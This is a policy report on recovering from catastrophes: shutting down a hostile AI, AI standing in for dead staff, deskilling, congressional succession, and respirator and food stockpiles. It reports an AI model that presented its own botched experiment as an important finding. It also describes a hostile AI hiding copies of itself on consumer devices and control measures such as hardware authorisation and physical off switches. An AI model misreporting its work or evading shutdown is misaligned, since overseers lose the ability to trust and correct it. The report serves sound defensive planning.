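Gruetzemacher describes measures of increasing severity for stopping a hostile AI system. The mildest measures isolate a single system or data centre. Stronger ones shut down networks and groups of data centres, and the most extreme shut down power and industrial production, which would disrupt medical care, food and water for perhaps billions of people. Gruetzemacher considers losing power the most dangerous, but also warns that losing digital networks for several days could cause severe supply shortages. The paper does not estimate how many people would die.

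A shutdown differs from most disasters because the staff and most of the equipment would still be there, as they were after Britain's fuel blockade in 2000. A worldwide power outage lasting months would be far more destructive. Farms would run out of fertiliser and fuel, and crews might struggle to restart a grid that had lost all power.

Officials deciding whether to shut down would have to weigh these harms against the danger from the system. Gruetzemacher proposes that a measure should be used only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. Suppose a shutdown would kill a million people, and the system would kill 100 million if it was as dangerous as officials feared. A shutdown that was certain to work would save lives on average if the chance that the system was that dangerous was more than 1 per cent. If the shutdown had only an even chance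 of working, the system would need to have a more than 2 per cent chance of being that dangerous. In practice, officials would be guessing at all of these numbers, probably within hours.

The shutdown might also have to last much longer than the emergency. Gruetzemacher argues that if people restore power and networks before they have eliminated the threat, they will face roughly the same danger as before. The surest protection is to leave some services off indefinitely or replace all the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that people would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival.

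A country might have to restore services because it was running out of food and fuel. In the example above, a country with three months of stocks would have to start while it still thought there was a 42 per cent chance that the system was active. One with a year of stocks could wait until the chance was 22 per cent. After a plague, by contrast, people could usually restart a mill or a court without making the disease more dangerous.

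### Can AI make up for lost staff?

AI could help an institution survive the loss of its staff or make the loss worse, depending on whether the AI keeps running. Suppose an agency has to do 1,000 units of work a year, of which its 400 staff do 400 and AI does 600. If half the staff die, the agency can do 800 units with AI but only 200 without it. An agency that had 1,000 staff and no AI could still do 500 units after losing half its staff.

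The comparison changes if the agency serves a population that has also halved, so that it needs to do only 500 units.

| After half the staff die | Work done | Share of need if demand stays at 1,000 | Share of need if demand halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with AI running | 800 | 80% | 160% |
| Agency with AI stopped | 200 | 20% | 40% |
| Agency that never used AI | 500 | 50% | 100% |

If demand does not fall, the agency that uses AI does more work on average as long as AI has a better than even chance of running. But if demand halves, the agency without AI can already meet all of it, and the other agency's spare capacity is useful only if it can help someone else. With a 90 per cent chance that AI keeps running, the agency that uses AI would then do an average of 470 useful units of work (0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 200), slightly fewer than the 500 it would do without AI.

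An agency whose AI has stopped meets 40 per cent of the demand it faces if staff and demand fall by the same share, or if nobody dies and neither falls. This matters most for infrastructure attacks and emergency shutdowns, which could stop AI everywhere without reducing demand. After a loss of control, officials might have to stop using AI even if it still worked, because they could not trust it. AI would be most likely to keep running in a pandemic, where it could also do the most to replace workers who had died.

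Failures would also be more uniform across agencies. Deaths would hit some agencies harder than others, and the less affected ones could lend staff. But if the agencies all relied on the same few AI companies, they might all lose 600 units of work on the same day.

### How much skilled work can AI do now?

The agency's 600 units are based on the assumption that AI can already do a lot of skilled work reliably. This is becoming realistic for well-defined tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The best models succeed about half the time on tasks, mainly in software, that take a skilled person about 27 hours. The length of task they can complete at that success rate has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

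The speed of improvement is better established than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

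AI has also improved quickly at paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for its successor.

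Open-ended work is harder for AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 met about 82 per cent of the requirements on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use.

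Results in ordinary workplaces may be worse than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecasts implied tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's models managed in practice, and 41 times as long as Google's managed. By Faisal's account, the real tasks were about 16 minutes long for OpenAI's models and nine minutes for Google's. METR's figure of 27 hours is for a 50 per cent success rate, which would be far too low for running a waterworks without supervision.

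A partly correct answer can save time if somebody is available to correct it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment so badly that 22 per cent of the runs could not produce an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would probably notice the mistake, but a novice who had recently taken over a dead researcher's job might not.

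The agency's estimated output of 800 units may therefore be too high. Suppose the people who understood the AI system best have died, and the survivors have to check its work more carefully. If the extra checking takes a quarter of a unit of human work for each of the AI's 600 units, it uses 150 of the survivors' 200 units, and total output falls from 800 to 650.

AI would also help some institutions more than others. In Perpignan in 1348, it could have drafted wills and loan contracts for the surviving notaries, though the law would still have required a notary and witnesses. Without capable robots, it could have done little for Western Samoa, where people needed others to cook for them and bury the dead, or for Egypt, where canals had silted up.

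### Does relying on AI weaken people's skills?

If AI stops, survivors may also be worse at the work than people who never used it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

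The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of about a fifth in their detection rate within months would be worrying. But the study did not randomly assign centres to use AI, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors may have found growths less often because they were busier or because their patients had changed. The study is a reason for concern about deskilling but does not prove that AI caused the fall.

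AI can also help people learn. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and less experienced workers gained the most. When it broke down, workers who had used it remained more productive than they had been before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

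The two results may differ because of how people used the tools. A worker who reads and edits a good reply practises writing replies, while a doctor who waits for the computer to mark a growth may pay less attention to the rest of the image. An assistant that drafted work for its users to edit might have helped barely trained teachers in Cambodia improve faster after 1979. Neither study followed people long enough to show what happens to a profession whose newcomers have never worked without AI.

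That slower change could weaken a society before any disaster. Gruetzemacher describes how people might gradually lose control, over years, as they came to depend on AI in many sectors and lost the ability to run things themselves. The loss might go unnoticed until someone needed the old skill again, as happened with the warhead material Fogbank.

### Who would keep the AI running?

AI depends on technicians who repair the computers and cooling systems in data centres, engineers who maintain the network connections, and power-station staff who supply the electricity. In March 2020, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed data centre staff among the essential workers who should stay on the job during the COVID-19 pandemic.

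A few deaths among these workers could stop the work of many machines. Suppose a data centre with 200 staff provides AI for 1,000 agencies like the one above. It does 600,000 units of work a year, or 3,000 per staff member. If those 200 people died or stayed at home, the loss would be as great as losing 600,000 agency workers. But 200 people would be much easier to protect from an epidemic than 600,000.

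After a local disaster, this distance would be an advantage. A damaged town with electricity and a network connection could use AI running in an unharmed region, and this help could arrive much faster than people or supplies. But a worldwide disaster could threaten the data centres too. Agencies could run smaller, usually less capable models on their own computers.

Computer chips would probably fail more slowly than the services around them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day period in which Meta trained an AI system on 16,384 chips. Training was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times, but software dealt with nearly all of the interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of the interruptions. If each of these faults had permanently disabled one chip, then at that rate about 9 per cent of the chips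 would have failed in a year, and half would have been left after seven or eight years. This probably overstates the losses, because many such faults can be repaired.

A halt in chip production would therefore not stop AI at once. But restoring production could take a long time, because it depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the finest patterns on them. Much of the knowledge is tacit, and the machines use parts from many specialised suppliers. If the survivors could not restart production before the existing chips wore out, they would gradually lose AI, and people would have to do its work again.

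A hostile AI system would depend on the same workers. RAND's study listed the ability to survive without human maintainers among the capabilities an AI would need to cause extinction. Until robots can repair power stations and make chips by themselves, a system that killed most of humanity would probably cut off its own electricity.

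## What preparations would preserve the capacity to recover?

Governments can prepare for the aftermath of a catastrophe without knowing which one is coming. After a pandemic, an attack on the power grid or an emergency shutdown of AI, survivors would need officials with the legal power to act, enough trained workers, and food and medicines to last until production resumes. Many of the preparations are cheap compared with the losses they could prevent. Few societies have tried them, so there is little direct evidence of how well they would work after mass death.

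### Who could pass laws if most of the US House died?

A line of succession settles in advance who takes over when an office-holder dies. The line for the US presidency has 18 people. If each independently had a 50% chance of dying in a disaster, all 18 would die in about one in 262,000 such disasters. But their risks are not independent, because most of them work in Washington and gather in one room for the president's annual address to Congress. As an easy precaution, one of them stays away from the address.

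A legislature is harder to protect because it needs a majority of its members rather than one survivor. The Constitution lets only elected members fill the 435 seats in the House of Representatives. On 11 September 2001, one of the hijacked planes was heading for the Capitol. In Roll Call's *‘What happens if we do die?’* (2026), the political scientist Norman Ornstein says that if the plane had left on time, more than half the House could have been dead or missing. Replacing them would have been slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuity of Congressional Representation* (2024) counted 110 special elections to the House since late 2002, for seats that had been empty for an average of 136 days.

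A 2005 federal law generally requires states to hold special elections within 49 days once the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies in the House. Only four of 110 past special elections were held that fast, and in two of those the departing member had announced the resignation more than two months ahead. Of the 33 state election officials who answered a survey for GAO's *Elections* (2024), 19 had not known the law existed, though a number thought they could comply with it. The law also lets overseas ballots arrive up to 45 days after the state sends them. If a state sent them on day 15, the latest date allowed, it might still be receiving votes on day 60, 11 days after the deadline for holding the election.

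The House also changed its rules in 2005 to cover members who are alive but missing or incapacitated after an attack, epidemic or similar disaster. It already defined a quorum as a majority of the members who are sworn in and living, so deaths reduce the number it needs. Under the new rule, after two lengthy quorum calls and a report from the Sergeant-at-Arms, the House can calculate a "provisional" quorum from the members who answered.

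Suppose 300 members die and 100 of the other 135 are too ill to attend. Under the older practice, the House would need 68 members, a majority of the living, so it could not meet. Under the provisional rule, the 35 who answered would count as the whole House. Eighteen of them would be a quorum, and ten votes could pass a bill.

Critics say this is unconstitutional because the Constitution requires "a majority of each" chamber, which they read as a majority of the seats, or 218. A member raised this objection before the House adopted the rule, but the Speaker does not decide constitutional questions, so the House voted to proceed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Procedures in the 109th Congress* (2005).

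Supporters can cite an 1892 Supreme Court case, described in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Practice*, in which the Court remarked that the House may use any reasonably certain method to establish that a majority is present. But the case concerned how to count the people in the room, and the remark was not part of the ruling. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since held in a dispute over remote voting during COVID-19 that members need not be physically present. Remote voting would help a House whose members were in quarantine, but it can't replace members who have died. A court could later strike down emergency laws, as the Supreme Court did with the decisions of the two-member labour board.

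The main alternative is to appoint temporary replacements, which would require a constitutional amendment. In 2022, Donna Shalala, co-chair of the independent Continuity of Government Commission, urged Congress to adopt one. PolicySoup's *H.J. Res. 199 (119th) Bill Overview* (2026) summarises the latest version, from July 2026, under which each member would list at least five people who could temporarily fill the seat if the member died. In an earlier version, the state's governor would have chosen one of the five within ten days, according to Roll Call's *‘Eye-opening, to say the least’* (2024).

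Such lists would probably work even in a very deadly pandemic. If half of all members and half of their designees died at random, about 218 seats would become vacant, and only about seven would have no surviving designee. Brian Baird, a former congressman who first proposed the lists, adds that they would make assassination less tempting. Without them, an attacker can change control of a closely divided House by killing a few members.

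The main objection is that voters would not have chosen the replacements. Rogers (2022), a former lawyer for the House Rules Committee, traces this dispute between quick appointments and legitimate elections to 1787. The proposal also covers only deaths, although a disaster could leave many members alive but unable to serve. Senator Carter Glass was absent for at least 1,580 days before he died in 1946, and nobody replaced him during that time.

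Members of Congress have introduced more than 40 constitutional amendments on the continuity of Congress without success. An amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states, and politicians get little credit for preparing for something that may never happen. Haiti's centralised state shows the danger of keeping a government in one city, but a simpler measure that lets Congress meet elsewhere has also stalled. In 2003 both chambers agreed that their leaders could convene Congress outside Washington. The House renewed its consent in each of the next ten Congresses, but the Senate never acted on the renewals.

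### How many workers would need protection?

Recent estimates of how many Americans would have to keep working in person during an extreme pandemic range from 12 to 48 million. Ordinary disposable masks might not protect them from a disease as contagious as measles. Elastomeric respirators, which have a reusable rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, offer better protection, as do powered respirators, which blow filtered air to the wearer. Mulhall and colleagues compared the supply of these respirators with the number needed for the first three months.

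| Reusable respirators in the United States | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for all vital workers | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| Needed to keep protective equipment in production | 270,000 | 110,000–660,000 |
| In national stockpiles | 440,000 | 210,000–670,000 |
| In national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| Those stockpiles plus manufacturers, shops and private workplaces | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |

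The national stockpile may be larger than this. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on defence against engineered diseases, reports that two federal departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024. Mulhall and colleagues based their figure on earlier purchases. But even if all 2.7 million are additional to that figure, the stockpiles hold only about an eighth of the respirators that vital workers would need.

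Filling the gap would be fairly cheap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the price of a reusable respirator at $20 to $40, so 33 million would cost $660 million to $1.3 billion. *The Four Pillars* suggests that 30 million could cost less than $500 million, but that would require a price below $17. The federation estimates that employers would pay about $3 per worker a year, since the facepieces often last ten years in storage and the filters five. By contrast, the 540 million disposable masks in the national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted 50 million essential workers less than 11 days at one mask a day.

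In tests, elastomeric respirators typically keep out at least 99 per cent of particles when worn properly. If an infected worker and a healthy one both wear models that also filter exhaled air, only about one particle in 10,000 should get through. Real protection would be worse, because masks slip and people take them off to eat and sleep. Mulhall and colleagues also recommend better ventilation and shift schedules that keep crews apart. Because workers could catch the disease at home, the team recommends plans to house key staff at their workplaces, but those with sick relatives might refuse to live there.

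Cross-training and reserve lists can help a waterworks replace operators it has lost, which respirators cannot do. In the earlier example of a control desk with five operators, the death of two left the others working 56 hours a week. Bringing back one retired operator would cut that to 42 hours, and bringing back two would restore the normal 34. A reserve list costs little, but the people on it need regular practice and a current licence. During COVID-19, Britain quickly gave thousands of retired doctors and nurses temporary permission to work, but hospitals employed only a minority of those who volunteered.

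Faster training is useful when a disaster kills the reserves too. A utility that has lost 50 operators and can train 25 a year needs two years to replace them. If it has already worked out which tasks a novice can safely learn in three months, the same instructors might train 25 operators every three months and fill the posts in six. The new operators would know less and make more mistakes. Cambodia accepted that risk with its teachers, but it would be harder to accept in a power station.

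### What would stocks and substitute foods achieve?

Stockpiles give survivors more time to restore production before supplies run out. Basic food is cheap to stockpile. An adult can get 2,100 calories a day from about 0.6 kilograms of grain, so three months' supply weighs 54 kilograms and costs $13.50 at $250 a tonne. For 340 million Americans that comes to $4.6 billion, not counting the cost of warehouses and of replacing old grain. Grain alone would be a poor diet, and somebody would still have to mill and deliver it.

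Medicines and spare parts are harder to stockpile. Insulin needs refrigeration and expires, so hospitals and pharmacies would have to keep a larger reserve and use the oldest stock first. Large power transformers can take more than a year to replace because manufacturers often build them to order. Utilities can share spares, but a spare that fits one substation may not fit another, and a disaster that damages many transformers at once would soon use up the spares.

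If food stocks ran out, survivors would need other ways to produce food. Researchers have proposed growing seaweed, converting paper mills to make sugar from wood, and feeding natural gas to bacteria that people can eat. *Civilisation resilience*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says such foods could probably help humanity survive a nuclear winter, when smoke would block sunlight. But producing the sugar and bacteria requires working factories, so they would be of little help in a long power failure. In that case, farmers could plant more land or grow beans to restore nitrogen to the soil.

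Feeding less grain to animals might help sooner. Suppose people eat 45 of every 100 tonnes of grain and animals eat 35. If the harvest fell by 40 per cent, the remaining 60 tonnes would still exceed the 45 that people ate before, though they would lose much of their meat and milk. Diverting the grain requires no new technology, but a government would have to be able to get it from farmers and move it to cities.

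Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Most of this research consists of models and small trials, so nobody knows how quickly a country could expand food production during a crisis.

Being able to run equipment by hand reduces the need for stocks. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and enough staff knew how to use them. To keep this ability, a utility has to pay for manual controls, more staff and regular drills. It would still lose the ability if an epidemic killed the crews.

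### What can stored knowledge replace?

The best way to protect records such as land titles, tax rolls and patients' prescriptions is to keep copies in several places. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg. But an attacker who can reach the copies through a network can corrupt them too, and survivors would need electricity and compatible computers to read them. Printed copies avoid both problems, though they take up space and go out of date.

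Manuals are most useful to people who already know part of the job. An electrician from another town could use a wiring diagram to repair a pump, but someone with no electrical training might be electrocuted trying. Printing a manual is much easier than keeping it accurate, because staff often find better ways of working and don't write them down. One inexpensive test is to have a newcomer start the plant using only the manual while an experienced operator watches for mistakes.

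An AI model that runs without a network could answer questions that a manual does not cover. A model with eight billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, takes up about four gigabytes if each parameter uses half a byte. It can run on a laptop, which a small solar panel could power for several hours a day. The main drawback is that small models make more mistakes than the best ones, and after mass death there may be no expert left to notice those mistakes.

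None of these can replace tacit knowledge, which people must practise to keep. The physicists who failed to build lasers from published designs would probably have done better with a chatbot, but it could not have adjusted the equipment for them. In Japan, carpenters rebuild the Ise shrine about every twenty years, and each generation learns by working beside the last, though even this tradition lapsed for more than a century during civil wars. A government could preserve skills in the same way by paying for occasional production of a critical drug or machine part, although officials may find it hard to justify making something they don't need. Stored knowledge also can't supply missing ingredients or give a survivor the legal authority to sign an order.

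### Would preparation make it easier to shut down a hostile AI?

Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order an emergency shutdown if they expect people to survive it. He gives priority to food, medicines and power, and thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have studied it most. He warns that losing natural gas would be especially dangerous in cold places in winter.

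Better preparation could greatly lower the level of risk that justifies a shutdown. In the earlier example, a shutdown that killed a million people was justified if the system had more than a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million. If preparation cut the deaths from a shutdown to 100,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent. But if officials acted whenever the chance was barely above 0.1 per cent, about 999 in 1,000 shutdowns would be responses to false alarms, and each would still kill 100,000 people. Preparation therefore makes it more important to have good evidence before acting.

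Gruetzemacher also wants to keep some losses of control from becoming irreversible. Robots would stop working unless they periodically received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control, and this check would be built into their hardware so that software could not override it. Large power stations would keep a physical off switch that nobody could disable through a network, and at least two people would have to be present to restart them. Gruetzemacher admits that these examples need much more technical work, and they would have limited effect unless most countries adopted them.

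He hopes that such measures would deter a hostile AI system by making a takeover harder to plan. This is speculative, since a system might instead act before the defences were ready.

Preparations for different catastrophes can also conflict. Copies of AI models on ordinary laptops could help survivors after a pandemic, but Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system might hide copies of itself on consumer devices and restart when people reconnected those devices. Officials could reduce the risk by storing approved models on machines with no network hardware, though they would first have to be sure the models were safe.

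Other recent proposals focus on the response itself. Gruetzemacher describes a 2025 playbook from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and a RAND framework that stresses coordination between organisations. In another RAND study, Vermeer considered shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, and releasing one AI to hunt another. Gruetzemacher objects that the hunting AI would probably need to be as unrestricted as its target. A 2026 study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined gaps in the UK government's readiness.

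### Would the money do more good in prevention?

80,000 Hours recommends work on resilience only "sometimes", because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priorities. It cites an estimate by Rodriguez that humanity would have a roughly 90 to 97 per cent chance of recovering even from a nuclear disaster that killed 90 per cent of people or more. If that is right, preparation can raise the chance of eventual recovery by at most 3 to 10 percentage points.

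Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a global catastrophe this century, and a 5 per cent chance that humanity would never recover if one happened. The chance of a catastrophe with no recovery is then 0.5 per cent. Halving either number halves that chance, but preventing the catastrophe also saves the people it would have killed. Preparing for recovery is therefore the better use of money only if it is sufficiently cheaper or more likely to succeed.

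Building resilience may be cheaper than prevention in some cases. 80,000 Hours says resilience gets very little attention, so the easiest improvements may still be available, and the same food stocks would be useful after many kinds of disaster. Gruetzemacher says resilience is also politically easier than slowing AI development or solving the technical problem of making AI safe. There is reason to doubt this, since the US House has failed for 25 years to agree on how to replace its own members.

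Preparation can also save lives long before recovery begins. A nurse with a good respirator is less likely to catch a disease or pass it on, so a stockpile of respirators that keeps hospitals open could also make the epidemic smaller.
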